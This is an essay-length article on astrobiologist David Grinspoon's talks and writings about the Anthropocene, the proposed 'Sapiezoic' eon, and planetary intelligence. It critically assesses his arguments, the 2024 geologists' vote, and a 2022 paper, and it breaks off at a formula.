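# David Grinspoon's Talks and Interviews on the Anthropocene and Humanity's Long-Term Future

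## Grinspoon's background and his case in the talks around his 2016 book

David Grinspoon (born 1959) is an American astrobiologist who mainly studies the climates of Earth-like planets, especially Venus. He is also a prolific writer and speaker for general audiences. For more than a decade he has told them that the human alteration of Earth is an event in the planet's history comparable to a handful of much older upheavals, and that people could learn to do deliberately and well what they have so far done by accident. He made this case in his book *Earth in Human Hands*, published in December 2016.

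Grinspoon earned his doctorate in planetary science at the University of Arizona in 1989 and then worked on several spacecraft missions. His October 2023 slides, *NASA Astrobiology Program Update*, list the European orbiter Venus Express, the radiation detector on NASA's Curiosity rover, and DAVINCI, a planned NASA probe to Venus. His work on Venus helps explain why he writes about human responsibility. The planet nearly matches Earth in size, mass and density, but its climate has evolved to a dramatically different state, as Grinspoon (2013) wrote in the abstract of a conference talk. Someone who has spent a career asking why two such similar planets diverged is likely to ask whether Earth is now at a similar turning point.

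Grinspoon researched the book at the Library of Congress, where he held the first astrobiology chair, sponsored jointly by the Library and NASA, from late 2012 until 31 October 2013. *Inquiring Minds* (Steinhauer, 2013), a profile for the Library's staff newsletter, describes a year of lectures, a daylong symposium on the longevity of human civilization that drew 150 people, and talks with Lamar Smith, then chairman of the House science committee. By 2016 Grinspoon was a senior scientist at the Planetary Science Institute in Tucson, Arizona. In July 2023 NASA made him its Senior Scientist for Astrobiology Strategy, the agency's senior leader in the field (Space Daily, *PSI's David Grinspoon Appointed to New NASA Post*, 2023). He left that post in 2025 and is back at the Institute. He is also an adjunct professor at Georgetown University.

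### Epochs, eons and golden spikes

Geologists divide Earth's past into units of very unequal length. An epoch usually lasts millions of years. An eon, the largest unit, lasts hundreds of millions of years or more. Earth has had only four eons: the Hadean, the Archean (from about 4 billion years ago), the Proterozoic (from 2.5 billion) and the Phanerozoic, which began about 540 million years ago and continues today. The current official epoch, the Holocene, is only 11,700 years old.

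The Anthropocene is a proposed successor to the Holocene. Will Steffen, an Earth-system scientist, recalled in the National Museum of Australia's *Reflecting on Anthropocene Day* that the term dates from a meeting he attended in Cuernavaca, Mexico, in 2000, where researchers on past climates kept referring to the Holocene. *Earth as a Hybrid Planet* (2017), a paper that also takes an astrobiological view, defines the Anthropocene as a new epoch in which human effects dominate many of Earth's interlocking systems. That definition describes how the planet works, but a formal epoch also needs a marker in a rock layer that fixes its start, which geologists call a golden spike. They must be able to match the marker with layers of the same age elsewhere. In March 2024 the International Union of Geological Sciences confirmed a vote against the proposal, so the Anthropocene is not on the official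 time scale, though the word is widely used.

### Four kinds of planetary change

Grinspoon sorts the great changes in Earth's history by cause. In a December 2013 talk at NASA's Ames Research Center, he presented a "taxonomy of planetary catastrophes". By his September 2014 TEDx talk in New York, the title had become "planetary changes of the fourth kind". "Changes" is the more accurate word because the last item on his list is not a catastrophe.

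*Random* change simply happens to a planet. His standard example is the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs about 66 million years ago. A review of *Earth in Human Hands* in The Space Review adds volcanic eruptions.

*Biological* change is caused by living things that are unaware of what they are doing. Around 2.5 billion years ago, cyanobacteria, microbes that had evolved photosynthesis, began to fill the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to most life at the time. The oxygen also destroyed much of the methane that had kept the planet warm, and Earth froze over until volcanoes had released enough carbon dioxide to thaw it. Seattle Astronomy's *Grinspoon* (2017), an account of a talk at the city's Pacific Science Center, includes Grinspoon's joke that the cyanobacteria presumably never discussed the fact that they were ruining the world.

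*Inadvertent* change is a by-product of technology. People burned coal and oil for energy, which also warmed the climate. Life had reshaped the planet before, but Grinspoon finds the speed of this change unprecedented.

*Intentional* change covers whatever people do to the planet knowingly and for a purpose. In Nola Taylor Tillman's interview *'Earth in Human Hands'* for Space.com, Grinspoon included reforestation, repairing the ozone layer, the Paris climate agreement, deflecting asteroids and preventing the next ice age.

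The scheme is useful for teaching, partly because it makes clear that a species can wreck a biosphere without being clever, so cleverness is not what makes the present unusual. It works less well as a classification because it mixes criteria. Random and biological changes differ in their physical cause, while inadvertent and intentional changes differ in the state of mind of whoever causes them. Much of present-day warming falls between the last two, because nobody wants it but governments and companies have known for decades what carbon dioxide does and have kept emitting it. The intentional category also groups ending a harm, such as by banning a chemical, with actively steering the climate, which requires far more knowledge and carries far more risk.

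### The ozone layer as a worked example

Grinspoon's most frequent example is the ban on chemicals that destroy ozone, and he likes to begin with Venus. Sunlight there splits carbon dioxide and frees oxygen, which should build up in the atmosphere, but there is almost none. In the 1970s, scientists trying to explain this realised that chlorine was removing the oxygen, and that chlorine also destroys ozone. A chlorine atom pulls one oxygen atom off an ozone molecule. When the pair meets a free oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms leave together and the chlorine is free to repeat the cycle, so a little chlorine can destroy a great deal of ozone.

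Other researchers saw what this meant for Earth. Refrigerators and aerosol cans contained chlorofluorocarbons, compounds so stable that they drift intact up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases their chlorine. The ozone there shields living things from ultraviolet light. Research on Venus was one of several routes to the discovery, and histories of the subject usually center on the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, who published the link between chlorofluorocarbons and ozone loss in 1974. In Grinspoon's account, some people then called the danger a hoax, tried to discredit the researchers and produced opposing "science", much as in the climate debate. Governments nonetheless agreed on the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industry developed substitutes, and the ozone layer began to heal. Grinspoon told the Seattle audience that recovery would take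 about another fifty years because the reactions that re-create ozone are slow. The time scale is about right, but he gave the wrong reason. Ozone re-forms quickly, and recovery is slow because the chlorofluorocarbons already in the air take decades to a century to break down.

He calls the episode an "existence proof" that deliberate change on a global scale is possible. That is fair, but an existence proof shows only that something has happened once. Grinspoon told the same audience that global warming will in some ways be inherently harder. A small number of firms made chlorofluorocarbons and could sell replacements for them, whereas fossil fuels have powered most of the world economy. The treaty was also an agreement to stop doing damage, so it is weak evidence that governments could agree on how to hold off an ice age, a goal to which he would eventually like to extend the argument.

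Grinspoon's 2016 commentary for NPR, *A Planet With Brains?*, restates his case in terms of feedback. Positive feedback amplifies a disturbance, and negative feedback damps it. Humanity acquired global influence before it had any means of global self-control, which Grinspoon calls the "Anthropocene dilemma", and in that condition amplifying feedbacks threaten disaster. He argues that awareness can supply the damping. This "merely requires recognizing a problem and acting to fix it", he writes, citing the ozone layer as an example. "Merely" understates the difficulty. People recognized the carbon dioxide problem decades ago but still haven't acted adequately, so the hard part is getting from recognition to action, which the feedback picture doesn't explain.

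### Terra Sapiens, the truck and the Great Promotion

Grinspoon calls a planet that has closed the gap Terra Sapiens, or "Wise Earth". He used the name in the titles of his closing lecture at the Library of Congress on 31 October 2013 and, six weeks later, his Sagan Lecture to the American Geophysical Union in San Francisco. An early catalogue entry for *Earth in Human Hands* (2015) gives the book's subtitle as "The Rise of Terra Sapiens and Hope for Our Planet", which the publisher later dropped. *We're at the controls on planet Earth, but we're not in control* (2016), an extract from the finished book in The Washington Post, describes the vision, in which people have grown competent at shaping the planet and use their technology to improve the survival prospects of all life on it, including their own.

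Grinspoon addressed the Sagan Lecture to scientists, and much of it concerned their duties to the public. He acknowledged in his abstract that activism makes scientists uncomfortable for good reasons, because it is hard to reconcile with honest scepticism. But someone who finds a house on fire, he added, does not just measure the infrared emissions and write a paper. He asked scientists to promote long-term and global thinking, and to treat that as a duty separate from taking sides on particular policies. He had told Steinhauer much the same that autumn, saying that he was working on "a perspective, not policy" and that this made it easier to talk to members of Congress. No doubt it did, but it also means that the talks of these years contain few specific policy proposals.

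The lecture also linked the human future to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, using arithmetic he was still using in Seattle three years later. If civilizations arise in the galaxy at a steady rate, the number existing at any moment is that rate multiplied by how long each one lasts. If one appears every thousand years and each survives for 200 years, the galaxy will usually have none; if each survives for ten million years, it will have about 10,000. Whether there is anyone out there to talk to therefore depends heavily on whether a technological species can live with its own powers, which is also the question facing people on Earth.

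For audiences who disliked arithmetic, Grinspoon compared humanity to someone who wakes up at the wheel of a moving truck, does not know how to drive it, and had better learn before it goes off the road. He was already using this image in 2013. A later Library of Congress post about the book gives a fuller version, in which the road winds, everything you love is inside the truck, and you have worked out a few of the controls without ever having had a lesson. The image conveys that nobody chose this role and that letting go of the wheel is no longer safe. It is misleading in giving the truck a single driver, since by Grinspoon's own account of the Anthropocene dilemma, several billion people have their hands on the wheel and no agreed way of turning it. Knowing how to drive also doesn't settle where to go. When Tillman pressed him on this, Grinspoon said he did not know what rate of natural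 extinction people should aim for once they could control it, and he listed the right global temperature and human population as further open questions.

Grinspoon's "Great Promotion" is a reply to Carl Sagan, the astronomer and broadcaster who had been his mentor since childhood. Sagan called four centuries of discoveries the "great demotions" because they moved human beings from the centre of the universe to somewhere near its edge. In his note on an *Interview with Wow! Signal Podcast* (2016), Grinspoon argued that the Anthropocene reveals the opposite, that people have unintentionally been promoted to a central role on Earth. He added that they may not be up to the job, but that denying they have it is a way of avoiding responsibility. The episode's title includes another of his slogans, "human up".

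The two ideas are strictly compatible, because Sagan's demotions concern humanity's place in the cosmos, and a species can be negligible there and still overwhelm one small planet. The more serious complaint is about tone. Salit (2017), in *Planet in Denial*, a profile for Brown University's alumni magazine, notes that critics have called the whole idea of the Anthropocene "arrogant" and "narcissistic", and that some suspect climate politics behind it. Grinspoon answers that "we have to come to grips with our own significance", and that people should give up the delusion that they can avoid responsibility for, in some way, running the planet. The first half of that answer is sound, because measuring an influence is not boasting about it. The second half needs a separate argument, because being responsible for damage does not by itself show that people ought to manage everything the damage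 affects.

In the book he qualifies this claim with some care, asking readers to see themselves as "apprentice planetary engineers" who ease off the harmful behaviour, take only the steps they know to be safe, and study the system in case it ever needs stronger intervention. He also flatly rejected spraying material into the stratosphere to dim the sun when he spoke to Tillman, because no one knows enough. The publicity could omit this caution. The Commonwealth Club's announcement for his appearance in Palo Alto on 12 December 2016, *David Grinspoon* (2016), describes him as calling on everyone to be "planetary engineers" and doesn't mention an apprenticeship. At the Pacific Science Center on 10 January 2017 he conveyed both the ambition and the caution, presenting the control of ice ages as a task for 10,000 or even 50,000 years from now, after people have dealt with the warming they are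 causing.

### The golden spike on the Moon

In 2016 Grinspoon also joined, half in jest, the argument over where to put the golden spike marking the start of the Anthropocene. His Sky & Telescope column *The Golden Spike of Tranquility Base* lists the usual candidates: the first atomic explosions, which left a distinctive trace of isotopes; the Industrial Revolution; and the first large-scale clearing of land, thousands of years earlier. He regards them all as steps in the change from one more East African hominid to a global force, and sees no single correct answer. If geologists must choose one deposit, though, he votes for the Apollo 11 landing site in the Moon's Mare Tranquillitatis, where astronauts landed in July 1969.

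Grinspoon gives three reasons for choosing the Apollo 11 landing site. First, its equipment will be detectable as long as the Earth and Moon exist, although the bootprints will wear away within a few million years. Second, only a species with world-changing technology could have made it. Third, it marks the moment when people first looked back and saw their home as one place. The third reason fits Apollo 11 poorly, because the crew of Apollo 8 had looked back from lunar orbit seven months earlier. The Washington Post illustrated its extract from his book with a remark by one of that crew, Jim Lovell, that the view made you realise what you had back on Earth.

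The proposal does not work as geology, and Grinspoon himself calls it "ridiculously impractical" for matching up events on Earth. A spike on the Moon cannot be matched to any layer of rock on Earth, whereas fallout from the bomb tests settled all over the world. He argues that nothing about formalising the Anthropocene is practical and that the exercise is about symbolism and self-image. Geologists who use the time scale to correlate rocks would probably disagree. His argument also supports the critics Salit mentions, because if the new epoch is chiefly a symbol, they are right that the case for it is not purely scientific.

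The column opens by asking whether other planets might pass through the same transition, "when cognitive systems begin to influence global systems". That question is central to Grinspoon's later lectures, and he was asking it before the book appeared. He had raised it even before the column, in a talk titled *Cognitive Planetary Transitions: An Astrobiological Perspective on the Sapiezoic Eon* at a conference on the Anthropocene at Macquarie University in Sydney. The *Videos* page of his website dates the talk 11/12/2016, but the conference ran from 9 to 11 December 2015, according to Macquarie University's *Keynote lecture on "The Anthropocene in Context"* (2015), and Grinspoon had already posted a link to the recording in September 2016. The Voroscope's *Quo vadis Humanity?* (2017), a blog post by a futurist who spoke in the same session, confirms the earlier date and reports that the talk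 set out all four kinds of change, with the Montreal Protocol as the existence proof.

"Sapiezoic", his name for a possible fifth eon, is therefore at least a year older than the book. He proposed it in print in September 2016, in the *Scientific American* article *How Long Will We Last?*, and again in the NPR commentary that December. The idea that a whole planet might have intelligence is older still. In October 2013 his website directed readers to a *Slate* article in which he contrasted "planetary intelligence" with intelligent life, and the abstract of the 2014 TEDx talk *Terra Sapiens* suggests that intelligence may become a property of the planet, as life did long ago.

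## The Long Now seminar of September 2017

On 6 September 2017, Grinspoon gave a talk in San Francisco that considered human effects on Earth on the scale of an eon rather than an epoch. The talk had the same title as his book *Earth in Human Hands*. It was hosted by the Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit founded in 1996 to encourage thinking on the timescale of civilization, which it defines as "the next and last 10,000 years". The foundation's first projects were a library and a clock meant to run for 10,000 years.

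The Long Now Foundation had held monthly seminars since 2003. In one of them, *Zooming Out in Time* (2006), the mathematician John Baez asked what 65 million years of climate history could teach people about the coming century. Two months after Grinspoon's talk, the ecologist Elena Bennett presented 500 local projects in which people and nature were already doing well together, according to the foundation's announcement, *Seeds of a Good Anthropocene* (2017). Grinspoon's message about the planet was much like that of Stewart Brand, who ran the series and had opened the first *Whole Earth Catalog* in 1968 by declaring that people are as gods and might as well get good at it.

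This account draws on Brand's summary for the foundation, a post that audience member Paul Miller published the next day, and *Welcome to the Sapiezoic* by Udell (2017), who heard the podcast. Brand summarized every seminar, and in *SALT*, an introduction to an interview with Brand, Brockman calls these summaries a highlight of the series. But Brand's summary of a few hundred words can't include every qualification from an evening's talk, so some of the slips below may be Brand's and not Grinspoon's.

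### Three boundaries in Earth's past

Grinspoon began by suggesting that "epoch" may be too small a word. Astronomers have learned that planets are common, and astrobiologists now want to know whether life is common too. To find out, he argued, they need to look for eon-scale changes on other worlds, not epochs. Earth has been through three such changes in its history, which Brand gives as 4.8 billion years (the accepted age is about 4.54 billion). According to Brand's summary, life caused all three.

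That is doubtful for the first boundary, the start of the Archean about 4 billion years ago. Brand says the eon began with the origin of simple life, but nobody knows when life began. The oldest fossils that most researchers accept are about 3.5 billion years old, and geologists date the boundary by the oldest surviving rocks. In his *Scientific American* article of September 2016, now headed *Can Humans Outsmart Extinction?*, Grinspoon had reversed the cause and effect, writing that Earth first became cooler and quieter and that those conditions "nurtured the emergence of life". Udell also says life appeared once things had cooled down enough.

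The second boundary, which opened the Proterozoic 2.5 billion years ago, suits the argument far better. Cyanobacteria brought about this transition by producing oxygen, which changed the chemistry of the oceans, rocks and air. "That's when life took over the planet," Grinspoon told the audience. Geologists chose the round date for convenience. Oxygen began to build up about 2.4 billion years ago and the change took some 300 million years, which may be why the podcast's description dates it to 2.1 billion years ago.

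The third came with the Phanerozoic, which began 542 million years ago in Brand's summary and about 539 million years ago on the current time scale. In the Cambrian explosion, most of the main groups of animals appeared in the fossil record within a few tens of millions of years, and animals that burrowed, grew shells and ate one another became widespread. Udell describes the explosion as the point when life "went multicellular", but simple seaweeds had done so several hundred million years before. Researchers still disagree about how far life itself caused the explosion and how far a rise in oxygen or some other outside change allowed it.

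So only one of the three boundaries clearly shows organisms pushing a planet into a new state. The rest of the talk relies mostly on the comparison between humans and cyanobacteria.

### What an outside observer could see

Grinspoon then asked his audience to imagine alien astrobiologists studying Earth from a distance, with the methods that human astronomers are developing for planets around other stars. The main method is to spread a planet's light into a spectrum and look for the wavelengths that each gas absorbs. Oxygen reacts readily with rocks and volcanic gases, so it stays abundant only if something keeps making it. An observer could therefore have noticed the Proterozoic change in the atmosphere.

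For the Phanerozoic he chose a different sign, forest fires glowing on the night side, which would have shown that the land had something to burn. But this sign would have appeared some 100 million years after the eon began. Plants reached the land tens of millions of years after the Cambrian explosion, and the oldest known charcoal is only about 430 million years old.

Now city lights cover the night side, and spacecraft leave Earth and, unlike rocks thrown up by impacts, are steered into orbit around other planets and moons. Miller took from the seminar that aliens would easily tell an intelligent civilization from simple life, mainly by what people have done to the land and the air.

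As Grinspoon intends, the exercise puts human activity on the same list as photosynthesis and raises the question of what kind of thing it is. But oxygen has been in the air for a little over half of Earth's history, while cities have had electric light only since about 1880. An astronomer who looked at Earth at a random moment in its history would have had a slightly better than even chance of finding oxygen in the atmosphere, and about one chance in 30 million of finding street lamps. Even today, an observer 1,000 light-years away would see Earth as it was a thousand years ago, with no lit cities or spacecraft. By Grinspoon's own test, a change is worth calling an eon if an observer would be likely to catch it, and human technology has not been around long enough to qualify.

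It is also unclear whether a successful civilization would look bright. In his interview with Tillman the previous winter, Grinspoon had suggested that "truly intelligent" life might not be wasteful, and that very advanced technology might be hard to tell from nature. City lights are a sign of heavy energy use, and a civilization would show them whether it was about to collapse or to stabilize. He also told Tillman that a carefully managed planet might be detectable because it was unusually stable. Such stability would be much better evidence of a new eon than city lights, but an observer would have to watch for a very long time to see it, and Earth does not show it yet.

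### A fourth boundary, if it lasts

Grinspoon then made his main claim, that Earth is "potentially" at another eon boundary, the point "when cognitive processes become planetary processes". Udell's post confirms that Grinspoon used his name for the new eon, the Sapiezoic, and adds that its hallmark would be people remaking the planet on purpose. Grinspoon then asked whether intelligence is a property of planets, as life is, whether it can sustain itself, as life does, and whether civilization is adaptive or "a dead end".

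The answers matter because an eon is by definition long. Many of the geologists who wanted an Anthropocene epoch would have started it around 1950, about 70 years ago. Starting with the spread of farming would take it back some 10,000 years, which matches the foundation's time horizon. The present eon has lasted about 539 million years. If that were scaled down to a single year, 10,000 years would last a little under ten minutes and 70 years about four seconds.

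A defender could fairly reply that every eon was once as short as human influence has been so far. Nobody watching the first traces of oxygen appear could have known that they would have a lasting effect. The shortness of human influence doesn't prove that it will end soon, though it gives no reason to think it will last. The evidence that would settle the matter lies hundreds of millions of years in the future.

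Grinspoon had written in his *Scientific American* article that an epoch becomes an eon only if it lasts for hundreds of millions of years, and that for this to happen "we have to endure that long". Mammal species typically last about a million years, and *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, so the "we" who kept a Sapiezoic eon going for most of its length would almost certainly not be human in the present sense. They would be our descendants, or successors of some other kind, who had inherited the job and still wanted to do it.

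People could leave a permanent mark on the planet without surviving, but it would probably not be an eon boundary. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs acted very quickly, and the boundary it left in the rocks is still there 66 million years later. Geologists rank that boundary below an eon, as the start of an era, and the asteroid did not become part of how the planet works. A human-made mass extinction followed by the disappearance of humans would be much the same. It might permanently redirect evolution and still leave a planet with no thinking beings.

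In the extract from his book in The Washington Post, Grinspoon looks back from 100 million years in the future and presents both possibilities. Our time may have been a brief climate spasm that left "a thin layer infused with bizarre plastic objects", or the beginning of a lasting phase. He was equally careful in his conference abstract *Cognitive Planetary Transitions* (2019), which proposed that the Anthropocene "could potentially be regarded" as an eon boundary. So he is claiming that if thinking becomes a durable part of how Earth works, the change will deserve to rank with the rise of oxygen. That seems right to me as a point about classification, but it gives no reason to expect the condition to be met, and it can't show that "epoch" is too modest a word for what has happened so far.

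### Influence without control

Grinspoon is hopeful because people have what cyanobacteria lacked: awareness, intention, collaboration and "maybe a sense of responsibility", as Brand records it. He made the same comparison when he said "We're slime, but we're smart" in *Cosmic Queries*, an episode of the radio programme StarTalk.

Grinspoon summed up his Anthropocene dilemma for the San Francisco audience as "global influence without global control", and added that people were behaving like "adolescent planet vandals". He did not claim that being smart had been enough so far. Miller nonetheless summed up the message as "We are, to some extent, in control", and Grinspoon had similarly written in his note on the Wow! Signal interview that humans are "in some ways, in control". The podcast's description includes the line from his book that we are at the controls but not in control. These statements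 are consistent if control means being able to manage a few particular things, such as ozone-destroying chemicals, without being able to keep the whole planet in the state one wants.

The contrast with cyanobacteria is sound for individuals but weaker for a whole species. A single microbe that stopped making oxygen would have starved and changed nothing. A country responsible for 1 percent of the world's carbon emissions that ended them tomorrow would pay the full cost, prevent about 1 percent of further warming, and share that benefit with everyone else. Its government can understand this and still wait for others to act. Warming results from the combined emissions of many people and institutions, and in the accounts by Brand and the two listeners, Grinspoon does not explain how their awareness of it would come to control it.

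Experience since 2017 supports the worry. In *The anxious a priori*, an essay on the geologists' rejection of the Anthropocene epoch, Damianos observes that political and legal action on climate change lags even though scientists broadly agree about it. In a United Nations paper written as the war in Ukraine was driving up energy prices, Day and Passarelli expected governments to respond to clear signs of crisis with "incremental and insufficient shifts to greener energy".

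Grinspoon's answer to this was, again, the ozone layer. Miller describes him as an optimist who thinks people already have the tools to control climate change and need to get good at using them, and reports him saying that the ozone hole had "almost been reversed". That was wrong, as his own fifty-year estimate in Seattle that January implied. A year later he was more guarded, telling Holland (2018), in *Planetary Stewardship in the Anthropocene*, that the necessary changes in energy and population were under way "but painfully slowly", and that a good Anthropocene might come only after a period of catastrophe. He also accepted the objection that talk of what "humanity" has done can hide the fact that rich countries burned most of the fuel, though he wanted to keep the species-level view as well. The objection also applies to "global control", since somebody would have to exercise it. An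 essay published by Resilience, attacking optimists about a "good Anthropocene", predicts "battles over who gets to decide" in a world where power is so unequal.

Making awareness the crucial difference raises another difficulty. The oxygen revolution lasted because every cell that photosynthesized gained energy from sunlight and water, so the lasting change to the atmosphere didn't depend on any cell being aware of it. A human arrangement that depended on each generation choosing wisely would be far more fragile over an eon than one in which looking after the planet was also the easiest way to make a living.

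### Innovation, restraint and reinvention

Grinspoon concluded that people must see themselves on a very long time scale to choose a constructive role. The planet could become Terra Sapiens, the wise Earth of his earlier lectures, through "a careful combination of innovation and restraint" and a mature relationship with world-changing technologies. The mention of restraint separates him from less cautious techno-optimists. In Brand's summary, he did not say how to decide when to innovate and when to show restraint.

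He based his confidence on history, saying that humanity is "unique in its capacity for self-reinvention". He told Holland that climate change had reduced the human population to a few hundred about 190,000 years ago, and that the survivors came through by cooperating in larger groups and passing on their skills more effectively. The *Scientific American* article adds a second near-extinction about 75,000 years ago, probably after a volcanic eruption. Researchers dispute both episodes. Even if they happened as he describes, small bands whose members knew one another and faced immediate danger are a poor guide to how eight billion strangers will handle a slow-moving one. There is also a selection effect, because only the descendants of survivors can look back, and they would find a record of narrow escapes whether their ancestors had been resourceful or lucky.

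Some critics reject the whole direction of the argument. Do the Math's *Cerebral Disconnect* (2026), an essay on a blog about ecological limits, asks whether people should put their faith in "novel human thought" or in ecology's "deep-time relationships". It points out that for nearly all of the roughly three million years that humans in the broad sense have existed, ecology set the terms on which they lived. Grinspoon uses deep time to show people how powerful they have become. The essay draws on most of the same facts to show how recent and untested that power is. His strongest reply would be that people can't return to the old terms by declining to think, since they have already altered the climate and will go on affecting it whatever they decide.

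### Genetic code and digital code

In the discussion afterwards, someone asked why people seem more worried about engineers hacking genetic code than digital code. Grinspoon replied that a monster people can picture may frighten them more than one they cannot. He added that people tend to learn through exploration rather than imagination.

His answer commits him to very little about artificial intelligence. The question was about public fear, and he offered a guess about psychology, beginning with "maybe". He did not say that digital code was the more dangerous of the two, and in Brand's report he did not mention AI at all. The guess is open to doubt, since films had shown murderous computers for half a century. At most he implied that public fear of a technology is a poor measure of its danger. His second remark is more interesting because it fits poorly with the rest of the evening. Learning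 by exploration works when mistakes are small enough to survive, and he had just spent his talk asking people to imagine the consequences of their actions millions of years ahead.

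## Lectures and podcasts on the Sapiezoic eon and planetary intelligence, 2018 to 2026

On 25 October 2018, thirteen months after the San Francisco seminar, Grinspoon lectured at Dartmouth College and went further into what people would have to do for a new eon to begin. He was a fellow of the college's Institute for Cross-Disciplinary Engagement, which brings scientists and humanists together. In his abstract, *The Emergence of Planetary Intelligence* (2018), he proposed that the Anthropocene could mark the start of Earth's fifth eon, because no geological force had become aware of its own influence before.

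Grinspoon set people two tasks. The first, for the next century, is to stabilize the population and devise an energy system that meets their needs without wrecking the natural systems they depend on. The second, larger task is to become "a long-term stabilizing factor on the planet", with technology fitted into Earth's physical and chemical cycles.

Population is the part of this agenda that is going best, though planetary awareness has contributed little to that. In 2024 the United Nations projected that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Some governments pushed for smaller families, China's brutally, but much of the slowdown came from couples who wanted fewer children for their own reasons. A global quantity can therefore stabilize when hardly anyone is trying to steer it, which is a slight problem for an argument that depends so much on conscious control.

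Managing phosphorus is one example of the longer task. Farmers spread mined phosphorus on their fields, and some of it washes into rivers and lakes, where it feeds algal blooms. *Intelligence as a planetary scale process* (2022), which Grinspoon later wrote with Frank and Walker, gives the human flow of phosphorus as about 8 million tonnes a year, compared with a natural flow of 1.1 million. A civilization that had properly joined the phosphorus cycle would recover phosphorus from sewage and runoff and reuse it for as long as it farmed.

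Grinspoon wrote that all this would take a deep understanding of nature, "including self-understanding", and "both technical and spiritual progress". He doesn't seem to mean anything supernatural by "spiritual". In his 2003 book *Lonely Planets*, he calls astrobiology a movement with "spiritual" grounds because people pursue it out of curiosity and longing, not for profit. He read that passage aloud in The Planetary Society's *Astrobiologist David Grinspoon on life, the universe and everything* (2022). Engineers can design a plant that recycles phosphorus, but people also have to want to keep it running for others they will never meet. In 2016 he had written that the job "merely" required recognizing a problem and acting on it. He is more realistic in the Dartmouth abstract, where he identifies the missing motive but doesn't explain where people would get it.

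### Why he prefers an eon

Grinspoon also discussed the idea on *Reversing Climate Change*, a podcast about removing carbon from the air. His first appearance, *David Grinspoon, Astrobiologist*, raised the possibility that any planet with a technological species goes through a stage of inadvertent planetary change. If so, the climate crisis is not a uniquely human failing, but that doesn't show how many species survive this stage.

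He returned on 1 May 2020 for *Geology Cage Match! The Sapiezoic vs. the Anthropocene*, to explain why he would call the new time of human impact and self-awareness the Sapiezoic eon rather than the Anthropocene epoch. In an earlier episode, *Have humans earned the Anthropocene?*, the science journalist Peter Brannen discussed two articles he had written for *The Atlantic*, one calling the Anthropocene "a joke" and one reconsidering. Brannen had originally objected that civilization has been far too brief to deserve an epoch, and the eon Grinspoon proposed is a much longer unit of time.

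His reason, as in the San Francisco seminar, is that human influence may be one of the rare, lasting changes that begin eons. The name "Sapiezoic" combines the Latin for "wise" with the Greek for "life". The name of the present eon, the Phanerozoic ("visible life"), has the same Greek ending.

"Anthropocene" describes what people have already done, and would still fit if they died out next century, while "Sapiezoic" describes what they might become. Someone can accept the Anthropocene as a fact and the Sapiezoic as a hope, although the podcast's title presents the terms as rivals. Geologists, however, do not name units of time that have yet to happen.

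### The vote of 2024

Four years later, geologists rejected even an Anthropocene epoch. A working group that had been studying the question since 2009 proposed that the epoch should begin around 1950, with its golden spike in the mud of Crawford Lake, Ontario. The Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy, which is responsible for the past 2.6 million years of the time scale, voted first, between 4 February and 4 March 2024. The official count in IUGS's *The Anthropocene* (2024) was 4 for and 12 against, with 3 abstentions and 3 members not voting. Smithsonian magazine reported only 2 abstentions.

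Two of those who did not vote, the subcommission's chair Jan Zalasiewicz and vice-chair Martin Head, objected that there was too little time for discussion, and then challenged the vote's legitimacy. The University of Vienna's *Statement on the IUGS Anthropocene Decision* also records the working group's complaint that its opponents had offered no scientific counter-arguments. The International Union of Geological Sciences upheld the result after 15 of the 17 subcommission chairs backed it.

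According to the IUGS, critics had three main objections. People were changing the planet long before 1950, through farming, colonization and the Industrial Revolution. The new epoch would so far have lasted less than a human lifetime, while units of the geologic time scale usually span thousands or millions of years. And human effects began at different times in different places, so no single date fits them all. Some geologists prefer to call the Anthropocene an "event", an informal label they also use for the rise of oxygen and the Cambrian explosion.

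The Conversation's *The Anthropocene is not an epoch* points out that the vote does not affect the evidence that people are transforming the planet. Nobody had submitted the Sapiezoic for a vote. But the objection about length applies far more strongly to an eon than to an epoch. The objection about dates matters less, because geologists accepted a round number for the start of the Proterozoic.

The "event" label may suit Grinspoon better than "epoch" would have, because it keeps his comparison with the cyanobacteria and doesn't require anyone to know how the Anthropocene will turn out. He does not appear to have responded publicly to the vote. He probably had little to retract, since he had written in 2016 that formalizing the Anthropocene was about symbolism and self-image.

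### What planetary intelligence means

Grinspoon had been using the phrase "planetary intelligence" for more than eight years when he helped define it in a 2022 paper with Adam Frank, an astrophysicist at the University of Rochester, and Sara Walker, a physicist at Arizona State University who studies the origin of life. The University of Rochester announced the paper as a "thought experiment", which is a fair description, since it contains no new observations and compares planets only schematically.

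Frank and colleagues define planetary intelligence as the acquisition and use of collective knowledge on a planetary scale, as part of how the planet's linked systems work. The knowledge has to act on the air, water, rocks and living things, so a global library would not qualify. Local decisions that happened to add up to a global effect would not qualify either. By this standard, even the rescue of the ozone layer is only a "nascent" example, because individuals and governments still made the decisions.

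The authors propose five properties that an intelligent planet should have:

- *Emergence.* The whole behaves in ways that nobody could predict from the parts, and it changes how the parts behave.
- *Information flowing through networks.* These networks connect life with the atmosphere, oceans and rocks.
- *Semantic information*, or information that means something to whatever uses it. A gradient of sugar in water is only a slope until a bacterium senses it and swims towards the food.
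- *A complex adaptive system.* Many semi-independent agents produce patterns that feed back on each of them, and the system has boundaries that respond to signals, as a cell's membrane does.
- *Autopoiesis*, or self-production. The system's processes keep making the things that those same processes need.

A planet gains and loses these properties as it passes through four stages.

| Stage | On Earth | Effect on the planet | What an astronomer might see |
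|---|---|---|---|
| Immature biosphere | Archean eon | Life is too weakly connected to the rest of the planet to steer it | Air close to chemical equilibrium, perhaps mostly carbon dioxide |
| Mature biosphere | From the Proterozoic | Life strongly affects air, water and rock, and may help to steady them | Gases far from equilibrium, such as abundant oxygen |
| Immature technosphere | Today | Technology pushes the planet into new states that nobody intended | Pollutants such as chlorofluorocarbons, and altered carbon dioxide and methane |
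| Mature technosphere | Not yet reached | A civilization deliberately keeps itself and the biosphere stable | Gases at levels the civilization has chosen |

The paper argues that humans have so far made Earth less intelligent as a planet than it was before them. Civilization has abundant networks, meaning and complexity, but it fails on autopoiesis because it is damaging the conditions it needs to continue.

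They express the danger as a ratio from an earlier climate model by Frank and others:

γ = (S × P × N) / (B × ΔT)

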